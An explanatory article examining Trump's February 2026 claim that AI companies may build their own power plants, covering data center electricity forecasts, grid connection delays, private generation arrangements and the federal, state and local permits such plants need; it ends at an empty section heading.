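# Trump's February 2026 statement that AI companies may build their own power plants

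## What did Trump say, and what did he mean?

In a Fox Business interview on 10 February 2026, President Donald Trump told host Larry Kudlow that artificial intelligence (AI) needs huge amounts of electricity, and that he was letting companies that build large facilities also build their own power plants. These are mostly companies that run data centers, buildings full of computers that store data or train and run AI models. Kudlow headed the National Economic Council during Trump's first term.

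Electricity was a minor topic that day. Fox Business' own write-up, *Trump to Kudlow*, covers interest rates, the stock market and Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve. Quartz, writing before the full interview aired, highlighted a prediction of 15% economic growth. But the Indian news agency IANS quoted the power-plant remarks at length in a report that The Morung Express published as *AI needs massive power surge, says Trump*.

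Trump said AI "needs massive amounts of electricity", more than the whole country produces now "by double". The grid, the shared network of lines and power plants that delivers electricity to the public, could not grow overnight to meet that demand, so he said, "I'm letting everybody that builds a plant build their own electric plant." The companies would "become like a utility" and sell any leftover electricity "into the grid". He said some of the plants were nuclear, some ran on oil and gas, and some had coal as a backup.

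In that sentence, the first "plant" is the facility that uses the electricity and the second is the power station that makes it. Trump had used the word both ways a year earlier, in a video address to the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. In *Remarks to the World Economic Forum and a Question-and-Answer Session*, Trump (2025) recalled telling companies to "build your electric generating plant right next to your plant". Read this way, the offer to Kudlow's "everybody" covers car and chip factories as well as data centers. Mathrubhumi (2026), another Indian outlet that ran the IANS report, said the facilities included manufacturing plants. That is the agency's interpretation rather than a quotation, but it fits the rest of the interview, in which Trump immediately went on to boast of record factory building.

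So a few sentences of television talk contain at least five claims, and they don't stand or fall together:

- AI needs twice as much electricity as the United States now produces.
- The grid cannot expand fast enough to supply it.
- Trump can give companies permission to build their own power plants.
- The companies are doing so, and run on electricity they make themselves.
- They will sell what they don't need to everyone else.

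Even if AI needs far less power than Trump said, a company facing a long wait for the grid would still have a good reason to build its own plant. The permission might also be real but used by few companies.

IANS quoted nothing about household bills, though they were a large part of why the subject was in the news. In the week of the interview, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press on a rare agreement between the parties that technology companies, not ordinary people, should pay for AI's electricity. Trump himself connected the subject to household bills in his State of the Union address later that month.

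### How a data center normally gets its power

An ordinary data center buys its electricity from the local utility, a company that supplies electricity to the public, usually at rates a state regulator approves. A meter at the edge of the site records how much the data center draws from the utility's wires. The electricity comes from whichever power plants on the grid are running, and if one fails, others make up the difference.

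Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that data center developers had said they would rather buy from the grid than sign contracts directly with power generators, because grid rates can be cheaper and the grid provides backup. Money was not the obstacle to building new supply, since Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were already paying for new generation and together invest far more each year than the entire utility industry.

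Connecting a customer the size of a small city to the grid can take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Such a customer can overload the lines and transformers around it, so its request to connect leads to a study of what the grid would need first, such as a new transmission line or a larger transformer, which then has to be built. *How Behind-the-Meter Power May Ease the Grid Crisis* (Bartell, 2026) gives the same upper limit and describes advanced factories looking for power closer to their sites for the same reason. Building a power plant generally costs more than connecting to the grid, but Musfika Mishi of the energy consultancy BloombergNEF told Newsroom America that speed is the biggest motive for building one.

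Two units that people often confuse come up constantly in this debate. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), measures how fast a plant makes electricity or a building uses it. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity, equal to what 1 GW delivers in 1,000 hours. *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 3 December 2026) reports an agreement to install generators at a site in Texas. A campus that drew 486 MW every hour of the year would use about 4.3 TWh. That is roughly a thousandth of annual US production, which was a little over 4,000 TWh in 2024 (Grant, *On AI, “We’re Leading China By A Lot” Says Trump*).

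"By double" has two possible meanings. Taken literally, Trump's statement to Kudlow means that AI alone needs about 8,000 TWh a year, roughly what China generates for all purposes. At Davos in January 2025, he made the milder claim that "we need double the energy we currently have" for AI to grow as big as he wanted. Doubling the total would mean adding 4,000 TWh. The two readings differ by as much as the United States now produces, and Trump has switched between them without remarking on it.

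### Three private arrangements

A private plant, one that a company builds or commissions mainly to supply its own data center, can relate to the grid in several ways.

The most common term for this kind of on-site power is "behind the meter". The generators sit on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so the data center uses their output before any of it reaches the grid. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has run dozens of natural gas turbines at its Memphis campus since 2024. A site with its own generators can also have an ordinary utility connection and draw power from both.

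Co-location means putting a data center next to a power plant that is connected to the grid. Amazon's data center in Berwick, Pennsylvania, which was under construction in January 2025, is beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant. The arrangement is contentious because the plant was already supplying the public, and any electricity that goes to the data center no longer goes to other customers.

An off-grid data center has no connection to the public network, so if its own plant stops, it has only its own reserves. Trump described such a site in his video address of January 2025. He said companies "don't have to hook into the grid", since it is old and could go down. They could also keep coal beside the plant, he said, in case somebody blew up the gas pipeline. Argus Media, which covers energy markets, interpreted the proposal as an off-grid gas plant with coal in reserve.

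In practice, people use these terms loosely. Newsroom America applied both "off-grid" and "behind the meter" to the same list of projects, although some of the developers may want to rely on their own plants only until they can connect to the grid. *Data Center Private Power* (Farney, 2026) reported in October that regulators and utilities were still working out the boundary between private power and continued access to the grid, and who pays for what.

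Trump has never distinguished between these designs. He can't have meant a fully off-grid plant in February 2026, though, because it would have no line through which to sell surplus power. His remarks in the Kudlow interview make most sense as describing plants that supply their owners first but stay connected to the grid, which is a different design from the one he sketched at Davos thirteen months earlier. Two weeks after the interview, Semafor still interpreted the plan in his State of the Union address as a new power system parallel to the existing one.

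The comparison with a utility is also loose. A utility sells to the public and generally has to serve anyone who moves into its territory, while a company that powers its own computers mainly supplies itself. Trump made the comparison again on 23 July, when he told company representatives that they were "essentially becoming a utility like Con Edison in New York", perhaps on a scale nobody had seen (Trump, 2026). He seems to have been thinking of scale and ownership of the generators more than any duty to the public. Some projects are a little closer to being utilities. Grant describes an Amazon data center project in Indiana with 3 GW of electrical capacity, of which 2.4 GW is for the data center and 600 MW is for keeping the grid reliable for the local utility's other customers.

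Trump has also described companies building their own power plants as a permission, a duty and something already happening. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. He told Kudlow he was "letting" companies build. In the State of the Union, he said he was telling the big technology firms that "they have the obligation to provide for their own power needs", as quoted in *Unpacking President Trump’s Directive to Big Tech* (Hitchcock, 2026). By August, he was telling an interviewer that data centers were not taking power from the grid because "They're making their own power plants." That was wrong as a general statement. Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026) pointed out that some data centers are developing their own plants and others will draw on the grid.

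### Where the idea came from

Trump had been making the offer since the second day of his second term. On 21 January 2025 he announced Stargate, a data center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, and said the government would make it easy for the companies to produce electricity "at their own plants, if they want". Two days later, in the video address to Davos, he said that putting a power plant beside a data center was "largely my idea, because nobody thought this was possible". He described the companies' reaction as "Wow, you're kidding."

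A year later, on 21 January 2026, Trump spoke in Davos in person. In *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the World Economic Forum in Davos*, Trump (2026) dropped the word "largely" and said, "It was my idea." He said people had told him that the country's old grid could never carry the power AI needed, and he had answered that the companies were brilliant and rich and could build their own generating plants. Two weeks later they came back and said they had thought he was joking, and he promised them approval within two weeks, or three for nuclear. The business reporter Roytburg (2026), in *Trump’s AI deal for Silicon Valley*, saw little basis for the three-week figure for nuclear. Trump said most of the companies were choosing oil and gas, and a few were choosing coal.

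Trump told the story again on 4 March 2026, at the White House signing of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to cover the cost of their own power. In *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (Trump, 2026), he said he had told "Mark" and "Elon" that they could build their own power plants. He presumably meant Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose companies both had representatives in the room. "Nobody believed me," he said. According to Trump, one company submitted plans without a power plant, and when he phoned to ask why, they told him, "We thought you were kidding." He described the idea as only "sort of" his on this occasion, but by July he was again saying, "I came up with the idea."

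Trump gave no dates for these conversations, and no executive's account of them accompanies his story. He was already telling the story three days after his inauguration, so if the first conversation took place as he describes, it probably happened before he could approve anything.

### Was it his idea?

The offer was not new in the broad form Trump gave Kudlow, which covered everybody who builds a plant. Factories have made their own electricity since the early days of electric power. Paper mills, refineries and steelworks commonly run generators on site, often because they need the steam anyway. Congress encouraged the practice in 1978 with a law that required utilities to buy power from many such producers, which let them sell their surplus.

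Even if Trump was talking only about AI, as he could fairly say, data centers already had power plants, at least for emergencies. At the March signing, Representative Darrell Issa of California described one "huge, beautiful" power plant after another at Apple's enormous site near Reno, Nevada, and at neighboring sites. He said the owners had built them as backup and had run them extensively only when California was short of power and asked for help. Issa meant this as praise for Trump's plan, but it is also a first-hand account of technology companies building generators before the plan existed. Trump's proposal went further, since his plants would be the main supply and run all the time.

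Amazon's arrangement at the Susquehanna nuclear plant is a closer match. In January 2025 Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported Trump's "largely my idea" remark alongside a decision made in November 2024, before he took office. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, had voted 2–1 against an amended agreement that would have let the plant sell more electricity to the Amazon data center next door. By then, companies and regulators already accepted that such arrangements were possible and were arguing over the terms.

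Amazon was buying power from existing reactors, whereas Trump wanted companies to build new plants, which add to the country's supply instead of diverting it. But Trump was not the first to make that distinction either. Mark Christie, who was one of the two commissioners to vote no and whom Trump soon afterwards chose as FERC chairman, had supported co-location on the condition that data centers went beside new plants. In his last week in office, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order to open federal land to AI data centers together with new clean power plants. Stargate also had its beginnings under Biden. PBS News traced the first report of it to March 2024 and noted that people already expected a massive buildout of data centers and of power plants to supply them.

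In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis, some of them without permits, to power its computers. That is the most awkward precedent for Trump's story, in which "Elon" is amazed to learn that a company could make its own electricity. Musk must already have known that this was technically possible. It is just possible that he was surprised to hear a president offer to approve such plants with little scrutiny.

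Trump can claim that he took up a rare practice early, urged it on the largest companies in the world and promised to remove obstacles to it. The timing supports him, since developers have announced the vast majority of their on-site gas plants since the beginning of 2025. But the wait for a grid connection and the rush to build AI were both growing over the same months, and Mishi said developers put up with the extra cost because of the wait.

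## Does AI need twice the electricity the country produces?

AI doesn't need anything like twice the electricity the United States produces, and no major forecast suggests it will by 2035. All the country's data centers used about 5% of its electricity in 2025, mostly for ordinary computing rather than AI.

Trump's figure for how much electricity AI needs changed during 2026. In February he said "by double". At the March signing, he recalled some people telling him at the start that AI would take "triple the energy of what we have now" and others saying double, "and that was just for AI". He also said that "by 2035 energy demand is expected to more than triple", and attributed part of that rise to new car and chip factories. By 23 July he again said double, "maybe even more than that", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge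 at the EPA* (2026). He added that "nobody's ever explained to me why it's so much electricity".

### The arithmetic

The United States generated 4,430 TWh in 2025, a record and 2.8% more than the year before, as Peterson (2026), in *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*, reported for the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. Twice that is 8,860 TWh. Multiplying by 1,000 converts it to gigawatt-hours, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average load:

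8,860 × 1,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1,011 GW

That is about a thousand large nuclear reactors running without a break.

The most detailed estimate of how much electricity data centers use comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) put US data center use at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's consumption. In their model, use grows by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring it to about 234 TWh and then 302 TWh. The 2026 total equals an average load of about 34 GW, so Trump's number is about 29 times too high, even if every US data center counts as AI.

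Most data center electricity isn't used for AI. In *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the Electric Power Research Institute, which works closely with utilities, estimated that AI accounts for 15–25% of data center electricity. For 2025, that would be 35 to 60 TWh, or about 1% of what the country generated. AI's share of data center electricity is rising quickly, and Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% by 2030.

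The largest planned campuses would also fall far short of using twice the electricity the country produces. BloombergNEF's list of US projects includes more than 70 of gigawatt size and a few as large as 10 GW, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). It would take 101 of the 10 GW campuses, running at full power all year, to use 8,860 TWh. It would take 133 data centers the size of Amazon's planned West Texas project, which is 7.6 GW according to Pomerantz's *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (2026).

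Trump's figure for American AI also exceeds forecasts for all the world's data centers. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts 2,354 TWh worldwide in 2035, just over a quarter of Trump's figure.

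The milder Davos version of the claim, that AI needs total output to double, is closer but still too high. The highest scenario in BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) is limited only by the supply of AI chips and puts 207 GW of data center capacity in the United States by 2033. If all of that ran at full power all year, which data centers never do, it would use about 1,800 TWh, or 41% of what the country generated in 2025.

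### What the forecasters expect

Forecasters mostly start either from the chips that companies buy or from the buildings that developers plan. Smith and colleagues start from chips. They use market data on shipments and an assumed lifespan to estimate how many servers and AI chips are in use, multiply that number by the average power each draws, and add the power used by storage, networking and cooling.

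EPRI bases its scenarios on data center projects. Its low scenario for 2030 includes most of the data centers under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario includes all of both groups and 30% of the projects in early planning. BloombergNEF also bases its main forecast on projects and uses chips only to set the upper bound. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) compares a baseline with a case in which demand grows 30% faster each year until 2030.

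In February 2024, S&P Global surveyed utilities' forecasts for the regions that grid operators run. The utilities expected electricity demand from data centers, excluding cryptocurrency, to approach 400 TWh by 2035.

| Forecast | Starting point | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | Chip and server shipments | 649 TWh (range 521–843), 11.8% of US use | – |
| IEA, April 2025, as cited by Smith and colleagues | Similar to Smith and colleagues | About 430 TWh | – |
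| EPRI, February 2026 | Projects under construction or planned | 380–790 TWh, 9–17% of US use | – |
| Rhodium Group, April 2026 | Growth-rate scenarios | 10% of US generation (14% in high case) | 12% (18% in high case) |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | Projects likely to be built | 118 GW installed | 194 GW installed |
| S&P Global, February 2024 | Survey of utilities' forecasts | – | About 400 TWh in grid operators' regions |

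*Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF's 194 GW would be about 20% of US power. That is the highest share in this group, and about a tenth of Trump's figure of 200%.

Forecasts in gigawatts tend to sound larger than forecasts in terawatt-hours because they often count the size of the grid connection instead of the electricity used. Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh is an average load of 74 GW, but they calculate that data centers would need 148 GW of grid connections to use it. A typical site draws only about half of the capacity requested for it because operators keep spare equipment and shut machines down for maintenance. Treating the 148 GW as constant demand would therefore double the estimate of electricity use.

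### Why they disagree

Smith and colleagues estimated 649 TWh and the IEA 430 TWh, although their methods were broadly similar. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about chip shipments, which even the people who sell the data find hard to estimate. Recent forecasts of how many AI chips manufacturers will ship in 2030 are as much as half the earlier ones, while forecasts of what buyers will spend have risen. The market is moving to fewer, more expensive and more power-hungry chips. Smith and colleagues' 2030 figure fell to 578 TWh when they cut shipments by 15%, and to 590 TWh when they instead assumed that an AI chip lasts four years rather than five.

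How hard the machines work matters more than either. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average draw by weighting its busy power and its idle power by the time it spends in each state:

average power = (busy power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

A server that draws 8 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle averages 3.2 kilowatts if it is busy 20% of the time. If it is busy 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, the average rises to 4.5 with no new hardware. Smith and colleagues changed both assumptions in this way for servers that answer users' requests, raising utilization from 20% to 30% and idle power from 20% to 30% of the maximum. Their national total rose by a fifth, to 782 TWh. Little measured data exists to show which assumptions are right. Some industry experts told them that idle power could be as high as 50% of the maximum, while a hardware architect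 at a large chip maker confirmed the original 20%.

Efficiency gains offset some of the growth in AI's electricity use, but nobody knows how much. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people are also turning to video generation and to agents that work through long tasks, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. According to EPRI, efficiency may not keep up with this growth in the near term.

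Recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. Installed capacity at the end of 2025 was over 47 GW, 16% more than BloombergNEF had predicted, and the firm has multiplied its forecast for 2035 by about 2.5 in 15 months. This is the best argument that Trump's number exaggerates something real. But if BloombergNEF had to raise its 194 GW forecast by the same factor again, and every machine ran at full power all year, the total would be about 4,250 TWh. Supplying that much would mean roughly doubling national output, as Trump said at Davos, but it's less than half of what he told Kudlow. The IEA has kept its central projection close to its 2025 one and thinks bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

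### Projects that exist more than once

Forecasts based on proposed projects include many that will never be built. A developer who doesn't know which utility can connect a data center soonest has a reason to apply to several. Each utility then counts the whole project, and anyone who adds up the utilities' lists counts it several times. According to EUCI, a company that trains people in the power industry, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie has found developers doing this, and other applicants have yet to disclose what they plan to build.

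Ohio gives a rough indication of how much of a utility's queue can be speculative. AEP Ohio, a utility, had about 30 GW of prospective data centers in its queue. Regulators then approved a tariff requiring data centers larger than 25 MW to pay for 85% of their contracted capacity each month, whether they use it or not. The queue shrank to 36 formal requests for a study, totaling 13 GW, according to Latitude Media's *The unsettled landscape of large load tariffs*. Some of the missing 17 GW may have been real projects that went somewhere cheaper, but manufacturers in the state told Utility Dive that the demand figures are still inflated.

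Phantom projects can cost other customers money. Sister companies of AEP Ohio in Indiana, West Virginia and Kentucky acquired 750 MW of generating capacity for data centers that never arrived, and EUCI reported that the companies were trying to sell it.

Not all regulators want to be as strict as Ohio's. In September 2026 the Texas utility commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that people in the industry say the way utilities make their profits is one of the complications. A regulated utility generally earns a return on what it builds, so it has little reason to doubt a customer who wants it to build more.

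Even a project with a single application may not get built on time. BloombergNEF found that companies that have never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects, which add up to 87 GW. It considers this a delivery risk but doesn't predict that the projects will fail. To account for the uncertainty, EPRI counts only a fraction of the early-stage plans, and it warns against treating announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand.

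### Where the tripling may have come from

Trump named no source for his claim in March that demand would more than triple by 2035. The published forecasts that show a tripling are for data center demand. In December 2024 Berkeley Lab released an earlier version of its study, backed by the Department of Energy. Reuters reported the study's high case in *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024). RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab* described the same case as a rise of more than threefold, from 4.4% of US power in 2023 to as much as 12% in 2028.

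BloombergNEF's forecast at the time of Trump's speech fits the 2035 date better. It had data centers reaching 106 GW that year, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). EPRI put US data center capacity in 2024 at 35–44 GW, so 106 GW would be two and a half to three times as much. It seems likely that someone told Trump that data center demand would triple and that he, or whoever wrote the line, applied this to the whole country, though no document confirms it.

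The slip would make a large difference. Tripling the 192 TWh that data centers used in 2024 would add 384 TWh a year, while tripling national generation would add 8,860 TWh.

National forecasts are far more modest. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA expects US electricity use to rise by a little over 420 TWh in five years, with data centers responsible for about half. Smith and colleagues project that data centers' use alone will grow by almost as much as that total between 2025 and 2030. In EPRI's scenarios, total demand grows by 2% to 3.6% a year, and at 3.6% it would take about 20 years to double. Trump was right that AI is only one source of new demand. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Harnessing Large Load Growth* describes a medium-growth projection in which electric vehicles use more power than data centers by 2036.

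### Shortages that don't depend on the number

The real figures don't require doubling the grid in "a matter of months or years", which Trump called impossible in March. US generation grew by 2.8% in 2025, already within EPRI's range. EPRI thinks the grid can support the growth in data centers, so the advantage of a private plant is speed.

A data center takes a few years to build, while power plants, transmission lines and substations often take many. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year, but the central forecast from Smith and colleagues implies 17.4 GW of new connections every year until 2030. BloombergNEF calculates that if the grid's pace doesn't improve, developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035 to meet the demand in its main forecast.

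National supply could also get tight. Utility Dive reported that Bank of America analysts suggested the country could need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over five years, and that they expected regulated utilities to add only about 93 GW. Other companies also build power plants, so any shortfall would be smaller than the difference between those figures.

The strain also varies widely by region. Data centers already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI expects that share to reach 41–59% by 2030. Up to seven other states, including Arizona, Iowa and Oregon, could pass 20%. PJM operates the grid in a region that includes Virginia. BloombergNEF predicted in 2025 that data centers would add 31 GW of demand there in five years, about 3 GW more than the new supply it expected, according to Utility Dive. Spare electricity elsewhere in the country is of little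 use to a developer in Virginia without power lines to carry it.

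## Whose permission does a company need to build a power plant?

A private plant saves time only if a company can get permission for it sooner than a grid connection. State and local governments grant most of that permission. When Trump told Kudlow "I'm letting everybody" build, he was claiming a power no president has over an ordinary gas plant on private land. He has much more influence over nuclear reactors, federal land and the environmental rules that state officials apply.

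### What Washington regulates

Since 1935 the Federal Power Act has put the federal government in charge of sending electricity across state lines and selling it wholesale, to buyers who will resell it. FERC regulates both. The Act mostly leaves power plants to the states, along with retail sales to the customers who use the electricity. It also exempts transmission lines for electricity "consumed wholly by the transmitter". A company that burns gas on its own land, uses all the power and stays off-grid may therefore never need FERC's approval for its generators or wires.

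But a company that sells its surplus power into the grid, as Trump's offer allows, normally comes under federal regulation. Such a sale is normally wholesale, and FERC has authority over wholesale sales everywhere except Alaska, Hawaii and most of Texas, whose main grid is largely separate from its neighbors'.

At the March signing, Trump asked the FERC commissioners to "please get us those approvals." They can't approve or reject a gas-fired power plant, but they decide whether to approve an interstate pipeline that might supply it, and they regulate connections to the interstate grid. Trump also credited Lee Zeldin, who heads the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with "getting you all of the permits that you need". The EPA writes many of the rules, but state and local agencies issue most of the air permits.

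Trump's examples of fast approvals came from a different industry. He said two plants in Louisiana for exporting liquefied natural gas had been waiting for 14 years when he took them up in his first term, and that he got one approved in a day and the other in a week. Federal agencies decide whether and where such terminals are built, so a president can speed up approvals by pressing those agencies, but this helps much less with a gas-fired power plant that needs a county's consent.

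### Permits for a 500 MW gas plant

A company building a 500 MW gas plant on private land beside its data center would probably work on several permits at once, but the land usually comes first.

If the county has zoned the site for farming or homes, the company has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit. Neighbors can speak at a public hearing, and the local board can refuse. No national deadline applies. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) cites the outlet's own polling, in which 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. The question was about data centers, but a board that dislikes the data center has little reason to approve its power plant.

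**State siting approval.** Some states decide centrally where large power plants can go. Ohio's Power Siting Board reviews plants of 50 MW or more, and its certificate overrides local zoning. The California Energy Commission licenses gas plants of the same size, and state law sets a target of 12 months for the process. Texas requires no such approval, and most of its counties have no zoning powers. A developer in rural Texas can therefore avoid both state siting and local zoning reviews, which could stop the same project elsewhere.

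**Air.** The Clean Air Act requires a large new source of pollution to have a permit before construction starts. What counts as large depends on how much the plant could emit if it ran flat out all year. The threshold is 100 tons of a regulated pollutant for a gas plant that also uses its waste heat to make steam for a second turbine, and generally 250 tons for one that doesn't. At full power, a 500 MW plant makes 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year, so the lower threshold works out as:

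100 tons × 2,000 pounds ÷ 4.38 million megawatt-hours ≈ 0.046 pounds per megawatt-hour

Even a modern plant with catalytic controls emits about that much nitrogen oxide. If the plant is over the threshold and the local air meets federal standards, the company has to install the best available pollution controls and model the plant's effect on air quality. Where the air fails the standards, the controls are stricter and the company must also pay for emission cuts elsewhere. The public gets at least 30 days to comment. The Act gives the agency a year to decide once the application is complete, but the agency can delay that date by repeatedly asking for more data.

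Some developers avoid this process by accepting a legal limit that keeps the plant's emissions just under the threshold. They still need a state permit, but a simpler one. Neighbors have to trust the operator to keep emissions within a limit well below what the plant could physically emit.

A gas-fired plant this size needs its own pipeline connection. If the new line is part of an interstate pipeline, FERC regulates it. FERC can approve a short, cheap extension quickly but takes much longer to review a major line. State regulators oversee lines that stay within one state.

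**Water.** The company may need a state's permission to take cooling water and another permit to discharge it. If construction would fill wetlands, the company also needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Before the Corps can issue that permit, the state has up to a year to certify that the project meets its water standards. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that the EPA moved to weaken this check on 2 December 2026, with a rule that sharply reduces states' oversight of pipelines, mines and other energy projects.

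A power plant may not need a federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of their own decisions, such as granting a permit or leasing land. A state-issued air permit isn't a federal decision, so a gas plant on dry private land near an existing pipeline might never trigger a review. Since 2023, agencies have had a deadline of one year for a shorter assessment and two years for a full impact statement. The review only informs the agency's decision, and finishing it "does not automatically grant or deny" a project (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

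### What changes for a nuclear plant

For a nuclear plant, the most important permit is the federal license that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires for every commercial reactor. States have no say over radiation safety, but they can block a plant for other reasons, such as cost. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1983 when it upheld California's ban on new reactors. The company also needs land and water.

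To build a nuclear plant by the traditional route, a company first applies for a construction permit, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the design, the site and the risk of accidents. The company applies separately for an operating license, which it needs before loading fuel. A newer route combines the permit and the license, but the company must settle nearly all of the design before it starts to build.

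Roytburg estimated that environmental and design approvals have historically taken four to five years, and thought that some small modular reactors could get theirs in less than two. TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, applied in March 2024 to build a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC granted the construction permit about two years later, in March 2026, well ahead of its original schedule. TerraPower still needs an operating license.

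### Who owns the generators

Many states give the local utility the exclusive right to make retail sales of electricity. A developer that builds a plant next door to a company and sells it the power is making a retail sale, while a company that generates electricity for itself is not.

Florida has one of the strictest rules on selling power. PW Ventures planned to put a generator at an industrial complex owned by Pratt & Whitney, the aircraft engine maker, and sell Pratt & Whitney the power. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court ruled that selling power to even one customer would make PW Ventures a public utility. Pratt & Whitney could have owned the generator itself without becoming one. By contrast, Iowa's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a company selling solar power to the city of Dubuque from panels on a city building was not a public utility.

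A developer of a private plant usually wants to avoid legally becoming a utility, because a regulator would then oversee its prices. This matters most to technology companies that don't want to run turbines themselves. They can sometimes avoid the problem by leasing the generators, which legally makes them producers of their own electricity, but they then bear more of the risk of breakdowns.

Three states passed laws in 2025 that make it easier for outside suppliers:

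- **Utah's SB 132** is for customers with at least 100 MW of new demand. It lets an outside company supply them from generators that are separate from the utility's system, and sets out a procedure for customers who want to use the utility's wires.
- **New Hampshire's HB 672** exempts off-grid suppliers from most utility regulation. The exemption depends on having no connection to the grid.
- **West Virginia's HB 2014** creates special districts where a private plant can supply data centers without the usual regulation of its rates. It also stops counties and towns from enforcing their own zoning and noise rules there.

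New Hampshire's law does not allow the surplus sales that Trump described to Kudlow. West Virginia's law does the most to speed up construction, but it takes away the vote that zoning would have given local residents.

The argument for these laws is that a separate system can't shift its costs onto other ratepayers, so the state has less reason to regulate it. A large technology company can also protect its own interests in a negotiation, unlike a household with one supplier. Utilities object that the biggest new customers would avoid sharing the cost of the grid, and might ask to join it later if their own plants proved unreliable. That objection is weaker where a law makes the separation permanent, though a legislature could be persuaded to relax that requirement once thousands of jobs depended on the site.

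In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the DATA Act, a bill to exempt off-grid suppliers from federal electricity regulation. The Federal Power Act already does not cover many of these suppliers, so the bill would mostly give them legal certainty. A federal exemption would not by itself remove state restrictions such as Florida's.

### What a president can change

Trump can't overrule a county board, but he can make it easier to satisfy the federal rules. In September 2025 the EPA announced a looser reading of the ban on starting construction before getting an air permit. Under this reading, a company could build the parts of a site that emit nothing while it waits for permission to install the equipment that pollutes. A data center could put up its computer halls, for example, while the state was still considering its turbines. The risk is that officials will find it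 harder to refuse the turbines once the halls are built. The agency said it would write the change into its regulations, which requires public notice and comment and can lead to a court challenge.

A president has more direct control over projects on federal land, where the government is the landlord. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to offer sites for data centers with more than 100 MW of new demand, and for the power plants that serve them. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites that month, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Private projects on these sites still have to obey the Clean Air Act.

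On his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency, which he cited in March as the start of a rapid building program. In the declaration, he told agencies to use whatever emergency procedures existing laws allowed, but he didn't suspend environmental law. The Interior Department responded by cutting its environmental assessments to about 14 days and full impact statements to about 28. A separate power lets the Energy Department order plants to run during a shortage. The department used it during a winter storm in January 2026 so that grid operators could call on data centers' backup generators. Neither power can give a new gas plant zoning approval or a state air permit.

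The president can do the most for nuclear power. In May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders on it. One required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Another required the Energy Department to have at least three test reactors running by 4 July 2026, under its own authority instead of the NRC's. Four companies met the deadline, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Announces Plans to Expand U.S. Nuclear Power Capacity* (2026). The last was Aalo Atomics, whose chief executive, Matt Loszak, said its reactor had started a self-sustaining chain reaction at 12:20 that morning. Aalo's target market is data centers, and Loszak said the company wants to make the ideal reactor for customers who supply their own power.

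That achievement is the best evidence for Trump's belief that approvals can move much faster. According to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, no privately funded new reactor design had reached that point in the United States since 1974. But the Energy Department approved these reactors as tests. A company generally still needs an NRC license to run a reactor commercially and power a data center with it. Data from the tests may shorten the NRC's review but can't replace it.

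A president can also withhold permission. Trump told the companies in March, "You don't get approvals for wind," and in July he said his administration had "not approved anything having to do with windmills" and hoped it would approve none. So his offer to "everybody" doesn't cover wind farms. A wind farm at sea needs a federal lease. Even one on private land needs the aviation authorities to confirm that its turbines won't endanger aircraft, so Trump has more power to stop a wind farm there than to authorize a gas plant.

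### The permitting law of December 2026

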